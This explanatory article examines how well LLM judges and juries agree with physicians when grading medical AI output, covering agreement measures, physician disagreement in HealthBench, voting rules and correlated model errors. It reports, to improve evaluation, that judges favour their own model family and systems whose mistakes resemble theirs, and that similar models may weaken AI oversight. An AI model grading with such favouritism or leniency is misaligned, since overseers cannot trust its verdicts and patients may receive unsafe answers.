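# LLM judges in medicine: when their combined verdicts differ from physicians' and why medical expertise matters

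## What is an LLM judge, and how is it compared with a physician?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades or compares text from another model or a person. In medicine, it typically grades summaries of patient records, answers to patients' questions or proposed diagnoses, which a physician would otherwise have to assess. An LLM jury is a group of such judges whose scores researchers average or put to a vote. Medical AI systems now write far more than physicians can read, so a judge or jury often assesses whether a system is accurate or safe. How closely its verdicts match physicians' depends a good deal on the kind of verdict and the measure of agreement.

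The main argument for using LLM judges is that they save physicians time. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that physicians took about 600 seconds to grade one AI-written summary of a patient's records. The study's best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents. Checking facts one at a time takes even longer. In the VeriFact project, described in *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements from accounts of hospital stays, or roughly seven minutes of clinician time per statement.

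### Word overlap and its limits

Cheap automatic scoring existed before LLM judges. ROUGE and BLEU, two metrics from research on summarization and translation, score a text by the words it shares with a reference text. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. Suppose a physician wrote "no evidence of pulmonary embolism" and the system wrote "evidence of pulmonary embolism". The system's statement means the opposite, but it scores 0.89 out of 1 on ROUGE-L because it matches four of the physician's five words. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) gives an example of the reverse problem, in which a clinician may reasonably record a "burning chest sensation" as "heartburn", which shares no words with the original.

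BERTScore, a later metric, converts words into numerical vectors and compares those, so it gives some credit for paraphrase. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that it can still miss negations, numbers and names. Genovese and colleagues describe an experiment with two systems for writing clinical notes. Human readers found many more contradictions about age, gender and body parts in one system's notes, but the two systems' ROUGE scores were almost identical.

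LLM judges' measured advantage over these metrics is less clear than the examples suggest. For MedHELM, their suite of 35 medical benchmarks, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared a three-model jury with clinicians on 56 responses. The jury's agreement with the clinicians was 0.47 (an intraclass correlation, defined below), and ROUGE-L's was 0.36. But on the 31 responses that were clinical notes, ROUGE-L's agreement was 0.45 and the jury's was 0.31. The uncertainty intervals were too wide to be confident in either ranking. The lost "no" is probably a better argument against word overlap, because a metric whose score hardly changes when a "no" is dropped can't be trusted with a single patient's summary, whatever its average correlation.

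### What a judge receives and returns

A general survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), *LLMs-as-Judges*, describes a judge as a function. In slightly simplified notation:

(result, explanation, feedback) = J(format, criteria, item, reference)

The item is what the judge evaluates, which in medicine is a candidate response plus the question or patient record behind it. The criteria usually come as a rubric, a written list of qualities with a definition for each score. The reference is optional and is typically an expert's answer or list of facts to compare with the response. In the judge's output, the explanation gives reasons for the result and the feedback suggests improvements.

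*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge at the Mayo Clinic that used Google's gemini-2.5-flash to check an assistant's answers to patients' questions before and after surgery. For each exchange, the judge received the question, the assistant's response, the type of operation and excerpts from approved clinical guidance. Following a decision tree in its prompt, it decided whether the question was within the assistant's scope, then whether the answer was good (or, for an out-of-scope question, whether the assistant had properly declined), and then assigned one of four labels. It returned the label with its reasons, the guidance it relied on, the severity of any safety concern and a confidence level.

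Judges most often score one response at a time. In the study by Croxford and colleagues, the judge saw the patient's notes, the summary and a nine-part rubric. It scored qualities such as accuracy and thoroughness from 1 to 5 and gave a yes or no on stigmatizing language. Other judges see two responses and pick the better one. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies, of which 42 scored single responses and 7 compared pairs.

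Flagging a violation is a narrower task, in which the judge looks for a specific fault, such as an unsupported claim or unsafe advice, and reports whether it is there. The judge in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) split each output into at most 60 claims and labelled each one as supported by the clinician's reference, contradicted by it or not addressed. Unlike a score of 3 out of 5, these labels give a physician a list of suspect claims to check.

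A judge's verdicts can differ between formats. It may give response A a 5 and response B a 4, then prefer B when it sees them side by side. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Good agreement with physicians in one format is therefore weak evidence of good agreement in another.

### Combining several verdicts

A jury needs a rule for combining its verdicts. Numerical scores are usually averaged. The MedHELM jury consisted of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model scored a response from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the final score was the mean of all nine ratings. Some researchers use a weighted mean, giving more weight to judges that have agreed more closely with human graders. For labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", the usual rule is a majority vote. A jury can also be one model run several times. Croxford and colleagues, for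 example, compared the median score from seven runs with the median of seven physicians' scores.

Requiring unanimity is stricter, and its effect depends on which verdict must be unanimous. One judge can block a response if every judge must pass it, but if every judge must flag a problem before the jury reports it, one lenient judge can keep it from being reported.

The rule for combining scores can decide the outcome. Suppose three judges score a discharge summary 5, 5 and 2, and a pass requires at least 4. The summary passes if the scores are averaged, because the mean is 4, and it also passes by majority vote. It fails if every judge must pass it, which is the right result if the judge that gave the 2 was the only one to detect a wrong dose. How many errors voting can correct depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes.

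### Measures of agreement

Researchers check a judge by comparing its verdicts with a physician reference, which is one physician's rating or some combination of several. At the Mayo Clinic, for example, two physicians independently labelled each exchange, then settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician where necessary. However, 13 of the 49 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed used no human experts.

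Raw agreement is the share of items on which judge and physician give the same verdict. Its weakness is that two raters who both pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the raw agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Weighted kappa is for ordered scores and counts large disagreements more heavily. With quadratic weights, a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one.

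Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each category, so a rare "fail" category counts as much as a common "pass" category. A category's F1 score is twice the number of items that both the physician and the judge put in it, divided by the number the physician put in it plus the number the judge put in it.

For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation that comes from real differences between cases rather than between raters. MedHELM uses one version of the ICC, (M − E) / M, where M is the variation between cases and E is the leftover variation that the raters don't share. Bedi and colleagues first rescaled each rater's scores to the same average and spread, so a jury that was always one point too generous would not have had a lower ICC as a result.

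Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, can also be high when two raters' scores differ, because it measures only whether they put items in the same order. If a physician scores four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the rank correlation is a perfect 1 and the raw agreement is zero.

A worked example shows how far these measures can diverge. A physician and a judge each grade 100 answers, and each passes 90 of them:

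| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Physician fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge and the physician agree on 84 of the 100 answers, but two raters who each passed 90% at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. Of the 10 answers that the physician failed, the judge also failed 2.

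A judge that passed everything would reach 90% agreement here, higher than the judge in the example, but it would miss every error. The next table compares both with the Mayo Clinic judge, whose four labels are reduced to correct and incorrect.

| | Judge in the example | Judge that passes everything | Mayo Clinic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 84% | 90% | 93.4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | 0 | 0.84 |
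| Macro-F1 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Bad answers caught | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 322 of 357 |

Raw agreement puts the second and third judges less than four points apart, though one of them is useless.

Kappa depends on how common bad answers are. A judge that correctly classifies 90% of the good answers and 90% of the bad ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the answers are bad, but only 0.59 if a tenth are. So a low kappa doesn't prove that the judge is poor. The most informative single number for safety is often the share of physician-failed answers that the judge caught, shown in the last row of the table.

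### Coarse and fine verdicts

Clinicians often worry about fine clinical distinctions, which are differences within one case that change its clinical meaning. A summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy and one that leaves out a childhood ear infection are both incomplete, but only the missing allergy is likely to hurt the patient. Claims that LLM judges agree with physicians often rest on coarser distinctions, and "coarse" has several distinct senses here.

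A verdict can be coarse because it has few categories. If scores of 4 and 5 both count as a pass, a physician's 4 and a judge's 5 count as agreement. Merging categories never lowers raw agreement, but it can raise or lower kappa. When Collaco and colleagues merged four labels into two, disagreements fell from 89 to 85 and kappa fell from 0.852 to 0.837.

Averaging over criteria also loses information, even when the final score has decimals. A response that scores 2 for accuracy and 5 for both completeness and clarity has a mean of 4, the same as a response that scores 4 on all three. The first may be well written but contain a dangerous error, and a reader can't see this from the mean.

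Some evaluations grade whole systems instead of single answers. MedHELM, for example, ranks models by win-rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons across its benchmarks in which a model scores at least as well as its rival. A system's overall grade can be right even when many of the individual grades are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel. At the Mayo Clinic, physicians put the assistant's accuracy at 72.2% and the judge put it at 71.1%, but the judge marked 50 good answers as bad and 35 bad answers as good. In the worked example, the errors cancel completely, so both raters report a pass rate of 90% even though the judge misses 8 of the 10 failures.

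That may be fine for choosing between two products, provided the judge's errors don't favour one of them, but it doesn't help the patient who received one of the 35. McKinney and colleagues advise against using a judge from the same model family as the system under test, since models can rate their own family's output more highly. The Mayo Clinic judge and assistant were the same model.

### Where medical judges are in use

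Li, Li and colleagues (2026) published the broadest count so far in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*. They searched five databases for work published between January 2023 and February 2026 and found 134 eligible studies. Of these, 7 dated from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

| Area | Studies | Most common use |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | 54 | Diagnosis and screening (19), mental and behavioural health (18) |
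| Clinical language processing | 28 | Clinical notes and summaries (21) |
| Medical knowledge and question answering | 24 | Correctness of answers (11) |
| Medical communication | 22 | Patient education and communication (17) |
| Other | 6 | Public health, research synthesis |

Within decision support, only 8 studies dealt with treatment and 5 with clinical safety and quality, so there is little evidence where a missed error could do the most direct harm. OpenAI models served as judges in 90 of the 134 studies, and GPT-4o alone in 34. Eighteen studies combined several judgments into one. The studies therefore provide more evidence about single judges and older models than about juries and current models.

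The review shows that the choice of measure also matters in real studies. Across 13 studies that reported raw agreement with experts, the median was 0.83. Ten reported Cohen's kappa, ranging from 0.59 to 0.88, and 13 reported correlations, ranging from 0.40 to 0.94. These are largely different studies of different tasks, so the three sets of figures are not directly comparable. But two measures can differ widely even on the same data. In one study, a judge had a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. The choice of physician reference can matter even more. In another study, a judge matched at least one of the experts 83% of the time but the majority of them only 51% of the time.

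## How far do physicians agree with one another?

Physicians who grade the same AI answer often disagree, and how often depends on the task. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* that physicians agreed on 67% of scores for one set of diagnostic cases and 95% for a set of questions about managing patients. A judge that agreed with physicians 80% of the time would look better than another physician on the diagnostic cases and clearly worse on the management questions. Researchers therefore often report agreement between physicians next to a judge's result, and some treat it as the highest agreement a judge could be expected to reach.

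### HealthBench's check of its grader

HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, uses an LLM judge to decide whether answers in health conversations meet each criterion in a rubric. To check the judge, OpenAI had physicians make the same decisions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the resulting dataset, in which 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts of "met" or "not met" on 29,511 cases. Each case is one answer paired with one of 34 criteria.

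In HealthBench, the judge, GPT-4.1, reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians' verdicts. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme of the conversation. HealthBench concludes that the judge agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree among themselves.

That seems right, although the first figure pools all the themes and the second doesn't. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two physicians grading the same case differed about 22% of the time. Two raters with those rates would have a macro-F1 of about 0.69, so GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as a typical physician does. That agreement isn't high, though, because the two raters would agree 65% of the time by chance, which makes their Cohen's kappa only about 0.38.

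*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a later Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, reported results less favourable to LLM judges. On 52 cases that overlap with the original English data, LLM graders agreed with physicians at a macro-F1 of about 0.67, compared with 0.73 among the physicians themselves.

### Why physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find out why physicians disagreed, which they did on 22.5% of the cases. They first used a statistical model to divide the variation in the verdicts by source. Which physician was grading accounted for 2.4% of the variation, which criterion applied for 15.8%, and everything else for 81.8%.

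The 2.4% means few physicians are consistently harsh or lenient. It corresponds to a standard deviation across physicians of about 6.6 percentage points in how often they mark a criterion as met.

The 81.8% is harder to interpret. Borgohain and Mariathas treat it as disagreement specific to each case, but their model had no term for the case itself, so the figure also includes differences in quality that physicians agree on, such as one answer meeting a criterion and another failing it. The rate at which pairs of physicians differ can roughly separate the two. With a yes-or-no verdict, the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11 here, and the total variance is 0.18. On that basis, nearly 60 of the 82 points are disagreement about the same case, still the largest part of the variance, and the other 20 or so are differences between cases.

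The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, depending on the statistical model. Across groups of criteria, the rate of disagreement ranged from 19% for those about expressing uncertainty to 30% for those about asking the user for more context, but the wording of a criterion and the length of the answer together explained about 1% of the variation.

Medical specialty also explained little of the disagreement. Physicians split on 21% of family medicine cases and 24% of emergency medicine cases, and none of the 300 pairwise comparisons between specialties was statistically significant. Physicians grading within their own specialty were no more likely to agree with their colleagues. This was a weak test, though, because Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded.

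Missing information had a clearer effect. Other physicians had already labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user had left out relevant details or phrased the question ambiguously. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty. These results suggest that benchmark designers could prevent some disagreement by supplying the missing details. Most of it would remain, though, because the labels explained only 3.4% of the variation.

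Some of the remaining disagreement may come from individual physicians being inconsistent. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who re-read a slide they had called atypical gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. Adding more physicians would average out this kind of inconsistency and, if it is common, give a better reference. But if physicians hold stable, different views, adding more of them would only measure the split more precisely.

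### How the choice of reference changes the result

Exactly two graders assessed 94% of HealthBench cases, so when they disagreed there was no majority. With more graders, researchers have to choose how to combine the verdicts, and that choice can change the result a great deal.

Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025), in *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, asked GPT-4 Turbo and four medical experts to pick the better summary in each of 246 pairs or call a tie. All four experts agreed on 19% of the pairs. As mentioned earlier, GPT-4 Turbo matched at least one expert on 83% of the pairs but the majority on only about 51%.

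The 83% overstates how well GPT-4 agreed with the experts, because four experts who disagree this often choose most of the possible verdicts between them. Given how they split, a judge that chose at random among the three options would match at least one expert on between 60% and 76% of the pairs. Random choice would match a single majority verdict only about 33% of the time, so the 51% is better evidence that GPT-4's agreement with the experts was more than chance.

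The majority is an unreliable reference here as well. Cohen's kappa between pairs of experts averaged only 0.04 to 0.24 across the five sets of summaries. Chen and colleagues also held out each expert in turn and compared both that expert and GPT-4 with the majority of the other three. Both matched the majority on roughly 45% to 47% of the pairs of summaries. GPT-4 was as good as an expert by this measure, but that is a low standard because the experts agreed so little with one another.

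It is easier to agree with a consensus of many physicians than with a single colleague, because the consensus is steadier. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians grade answers to 200 exam-style questions. The average kappa was 0.61 between two physicians and 0.71 between each physician and the consensus of the other nine. The best of nine LLM judges, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.69 with the physicians' consensus. The fair comparison is with the 0.71, since both figures measure agreement with a consensus. By that comparison, the judge did very slightly worse than the average physician, although it would look better than a physician if compared with the 0.61.

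Averaging several LLM judges' scores has a similar effect. Agreement between the MedHELM jury and clinicians was 0.47, slightly above the 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas think this is probably because the jury is more consistent, not because its judgment is better.

### Can a judge with physician-level agreement replace a physician?

*WER is Unaware* (2025) examines whether speech-recognition errors change the meaning of clinical conversations. Its LLM judge matched the reference labels 90% of the time, while two clinicians matched them 94% and 80% of the time. The study takes this as evidence that the judge works within the normal range of expert opinion, which comes close to arguing that a judge can replace a physician if it agrees with physicians as well as they agree with each other.

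*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses physicians' scores to set a pass mark for automated graders. A grader passes if its macro-F1 is at least the lower quartile of three physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their mean. Under the first condition, a grader can pass while doing worse than two of the three physicians. The second is easier to meet in a smaller study, because the confidence interval is wider.

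The rate at which physicians agree with one another isn't really a ceiling on how often a judge can agree with them. Suppose that every HealthBench case had two physician graders and that they split on 22.5% of cases. On a split case, any verdict matches exactly one of the two. A judge that gave the same verdict as the physicians whenever they agreed would therefore match about 89% of all individual verdicts, well above the physicians' 77.5% agreement with each other. A judge that matched only 77.5% of the verdicts would contradict both physicians on about one in seven of the cases where they agreed.

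In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) found a gap of this kind outside medicine. They used Claude 3 Sonnet to judge whether one sentence follows from another in 10,000 pairs, each with five human labels. Overall, chance-corrected agreement was 0.72 between the model and the human majority, and 0.70 among the humans. But on the 58% of items where all five humans agreed, the model's agreement with them was only 0.83, while theirs with one another was 1.00 by definition. The overall figures were similar because they included the items on which the humans disagreed.

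This comparison is somewhat biased against the model because Elangovan and colleagues selected items on which the humans agreed. A sixth person would probably have fallen short of 1.00 too. The HealthBench arithmetic has the same bias, since a third physician with typical agreement would also contradict the first two in about one in seven of the cases where they agreed. So the gap alone doesn't show that a judge is worse than another physician. Showing that requires comparing the kinds of mistakes each makes.

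In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in HealthBench conversations and tested whether AI models acknowledged that information was missing or answered with unjustified confidence. Two independent clinicians and four LLM judges graded the same 50 responses. The table compares the stricter clinician and three of the judges with the more lenient clinician.

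| Compared with the more lenient clinician | Cohen's kappa | Responses passed that the clinician failed | Responses failed that the clinician passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stricter clinician | 0.47 | 2 | 11 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.45 | 5 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.42 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.40 | 9 | 2 |

The kappas are nearly equal, and with only 50 responses the differences between them mean little, but GPT-5.5 and the stricter clinician make almost opposite mistakes. If the purpose is to catch overconfident medical answers, replacing that clinician with GPT-5.5 would let through 9 responses that the lenient clinician failed, instead of 2. Compared with a consensus of the two clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, all four judges were too lenient more often than too strict. GPT-5.5 was too lenient 16 times and too strict once.

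Critics of the inference sometimes assume that physicians' disagreements are scattered while a judge's errors run in one direction. Elangovan and colleagues argue more generally that standard agreement measures allow for random errors, but machines' errors tend to be systematic. Afrasyab's clinicians don't fit the assumption about physicians, since their disagreements ran 11 to 2 in one direction. HealthBench's physicians fit it better, because they differed so little in overall leniency. A study can also balance out a lenient physician by recruiting others, but if a single judge grades everything, its leniency raises every average.

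Similar agreement can hide other differences. In the German study, physicians could decline to grade an answer if they lacked the expertise, and the median physician did so for 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash never declined in 19,000 gradings. Philipp and colleagues left declined answers out of the kappa calculation, so kappa doesn't reflect this difference. In the summary study, GPT-4 agreed with two people without medical training on 64% of pairs from the three simpler sets, and with the experts on 51%. When it sided with the laypeople against the experts, it often did so because of fluency or surface detail, while the experts gave more weight to clinical accuracy.

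Agreement between LLM judges and physicians can also depend on the form of the verdict. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an evaluation of advice on treating children in which LLM judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. When prompted for a pass or a fail instead, the same judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

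When physicians disagree with one another, it isn't an error for an LLM judge to disagree with one of them. A benchmark that keeps only one label per case can't distinguish a judge that is wrong from one that agrees with the minority. Sometimes the judge disagrees with the label because the label is wrong. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), medical adjudicators reviewed 124 passages from chatbot answers where an LLM judge had disagreed with the original expert label. They confirmed factual errors that the judge had flagged and the original annotator had missed.

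This reply works for cases where physicians disagree, but it is much weaker where two physicians independently agree. Both can miss the same error, but an LLM judge's verdict that contradicts theirs needs other evidence to support it.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a more careful way to decide whether a model can replace a human annotator. The method needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one annotator and checks, for each item, whether the model or that annotator is closer to the remaining ones. A statistical test then determines whether the model does at least as well as the annotator, within a margin that allows for the model's lower cost. The researcher repeats this for every annotator, and the model passes if it meets this standard against at least half of them.

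The test compares like with like, which many medical studies don't. However, most HealthBench cases have too few graders for the test. The test also gives every item equal weight, so a judge could pass while making nearly all of its mistakes on the unsafe answers. A medical study would also need to report how often the judge contradicts physicians who agree with one another, and how many of those errors are too lenient.

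## What does combining several judges fix, and what does it leave?

Combining judges removes mistakes that differ from judge to judge but keeps the ones they share. If one judge in three misreads a dose, the other two can outvote it, but if all three overlook a missing allergy, voting can't correct the error. Judges often go wrong on the same answers, which limits the benefit of combining them.

### Averaging scores

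Suppose m judges score the same answers, and a judge's error is the difference between its score and the score physicians would give. Part of the error is a bias, b, that the judges have in common, such as scoring half a point too high. The rest is noise that varies from answer to answer, with variance s². If r is the correlation between any two judges' noise, the expected squared error of their mean score is:

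b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/m]

Adding judges shrinks only the (1 − r)/m part, so b² stays the same and the noise term never falls below s²r, however large the jury is. When judges have different biases, b is the average of those biases, so a lenient judge and a strict one can partly offset each other.

A useful summary is the effective number of judges, meaning the number of fully independent judges whose mean would be just as noisy. The mean of n independent judges has a noise variance of s²/n, and setting that equal to the noise term above gives:

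effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With r = 0.6, three judges are worth about 1.4 independent judges and ten are worth about 1.6. No jury, however large, can be worth more than 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The table shows the resulting squared error when the judges score half a point too high on average and their noise has a standard deviation of one point.

| Number of judges | Squared error if noise is independent | Squared error if r = 0.6 |
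|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| No limit | 0.25 | 0.85 |

Averaging can't remove the bias, but researchers who know its size can subtract it. The jury in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) was consistently stricter than expert panels, although its three members agreed closely, so the researchers calibrated it against the panels' scores. Subtracting a constant doesn't reduce s²r, however, because shared mistakes can make the scores too high on some answers and too low on others.

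### Majority votes and Condorcet's theorem

The classic argument for voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that each voter has the same probability p > 1/2 of being right and that the voters' errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right then approaches 1 as the number of voters increases through the odd numbers. For three voters it is 3p² − 2p³, so three judges that are each right 89.5% of the time would reach a correct majority verdict 96.9% of the time.

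The assumption that judges err independently is weak. Voters who never communicate can still make correlated errors because they share evidence, concepts and methods (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). The judges in an LLM jury usually read the same record and rubric, and their developers may have trained them on much of the same text.

A more realistic model separates easy answers from hard ones. Suppose 90% of answers are routine, and each judge grades 95% of those correctly. For the other 10%, the verdict depends on a fine clinical distinction, and each judge is right only 40% of the time. Within each group, the judges' errors are independent.

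| | One judge | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine answers | 95% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Hard answers | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| All answers | 89.5% | 92.9% | 93.1% | 92.7% |

Voting among three judges raises overall accuracy from 89.5% to 92.9% but lowers accuracy on the hard answers from 40% to 35%. Out of 1,000 answers, a single judge would get 45 routine ones and 60 hard ones wrong, while three judges voting together would get about 7 routine ones and 65 hard ones wrong. Reporting only overall accuracy would hide the decline on hard answers.

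Majority voting improves accuracy on routine answers, where each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, but reduces it on hard ones, where each judge is more likely to be wrong. On hard answers, the outvoted judge is often the one that was right. Adding judges beyond five loses more accuracy on hard answers than it gains on routine ones, so overall accuracy falls towards 90%, the share of answers that are routine. Even when all three judges agree on a hard answer, they are wrong 77% of the time.

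The 40% is an assumption. If each judge were instead right about 60% of the hard answers, a vote of three would raise that to 65%. So researchers can't tell from overall accuracy whether voting helps or hurts on fine clinical distinctions. They have to measure the judges on the hard answers separately.

Correlated errors can sometimes be less harmful than independent ones. If the three judges made identical mistakes on the hard answers, the vote would be right on 40% of them, compared with 35% if their errors were independent. The jury would then be as accurate on these answers as a single judge.

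### Which errors each rule lets through

An evaluation of medical answers can pass a dangerous answer or fail a good one, and changing the voting rule to make one error rarer makes the other more common. Suppose three judges err independently, each passing 30% of dangerous answers and failing 10% of good ones.

| Rule | Dangerous answers passed | Good answers failed |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 30% | 10% |
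| A majority must pass the answer | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| All three must pass it | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| One pass is enough | 65.7% | 0.1% |

Majority voting reduces both errors, but it helps much less with dangerous answers because the judges are worse at recognizing them. Requiring every judge to pass an answer catches nearly all of the dangerous ones but also fails more than a quarter of the good ones. That share grows as similar judges are added and would reach 61% with nine.

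*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) applies the strict rule to database code, accepting a query only when every judge approves it. This makes sense when accepting a bad query would do serious harm and a person can review the rejections. It would be a poor way to estimate how often a medical system gives good answers, because the estimate would fall with every judge added.

The figures for unanimity depend heavily on the judges making independent errors. If all three judges miss the same 30% of dangerous answers, every rule in the table passes 30% of them. Real juries fall somewhere between fully independent and identical errors. In Afrasyab's missing-information study, requiring all four judges to pass a response, instead of only two, reduced the number of passed responses that the stricter clinician had failed from 16 to 8. All four judges were too lenient on those 8.

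A mean reflects how bad each judge thinks an answer is, while a majority vote counts only whether each judge passed it. With a pass mark of 4, scores of 4, 4 and 2 pass by majority but fail on the mean, which is 3.3. The discharge summary's scores of 5, 5 and 2 have a mean of 4, so it passed both ways. An answer with a fault that only one judge noticed can therefore still pass on the mean if the other judges liked the rest of it enough.

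### The first LLM juries

LLM juries became popular after Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues at the AI company Cohere proposed them in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) as an alternative to GPT-4, then the usual judge. Their jury combined three smaller models from different developers: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The jury voted on whether answers to factual questions were correct, and averaged its scores when comparing chatbots. It cost between a seventh and an eighth as much as GPT-4.

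On three sets of factual questions, the jury's Cohen's kappa with human annotators was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. But the best single member of the jury scored 0.75, 0.90 and 0.87, so combining the judges added very little. Most of the jury's advantage over GPT-4 came from having members that were better at this task. The task was also simple, as the judges only had to check whether an answer contained the reference answer. GPT-4 seems to have overcomplicated it, since an instruction not to overthink raised its kappa on the first set from 0.63 to about 0.73.

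The jury did reduce favouritism. On one set of questions, Verga and colleagues found that each model, acting as a judge, overrated its own answers more than any other judge did. On another set, they measured the gap between the accuracy a judge assigned to each tested model and the accuracy human annotators assigned. The standard deviation of that gap across models was 6.1 points when GPT-3.5 was the judge and 2.2 points for the jury. Averaging should fix this kind of error because each judge favours a different model.

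### Correlated scores and correlated errors

Good judges should give similar scores because they are responding to the same differences in quality, so high agreement between judges isn't by itself a sign of shared errors.

Different juries can produce the same correlation between judges' scores. In one jury, real quality might account for 60% of the variance in each judge's scores, with independent noise making up the rest. In another, quality might account for only 20%, with the judges' noise correlated at 0.5. Any two judges' scores correlate at 0.6 in both juries (in the second, 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8). But averaging three judges' scores leaves noise equal to 13% of one judge's variance in the first jury and 53% in the second. Telling which kind of jury it is requires comparing its scores with a physician reference.

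*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges outside medicine, on seven sets of graded texts that included essays and chatbot replies. It tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash against Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and writes no explanation. On every set, the four judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For one set of assistant replies, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and human labels.

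Part of that gap may come from a shared bias. On six of the seven sets, all four judges scored lower on average than the human raters. Calibration could correct that bias, but the judges also made the same individual mistakes. Although Jev is designed differently from the LLM judges, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time when Jev was wrong and most confident, compared with the 50% that independent errors would produce.

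### How often models make the same mistakes

The broadest evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, where researchers can easily check whether two models chose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

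In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, across 130 models, that models from different developers grew more alike as they grew more capable. Their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement expected from two models' accuracy alone and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. They warn that this trend could undermine LLM juries.

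A judge can also share errors with the system it grades. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. If every member of a jury shares an error with the system under test, they will all tend to be too lenient, and adding members won't remove that bias.

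*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated errors affect a jury's verdicts. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

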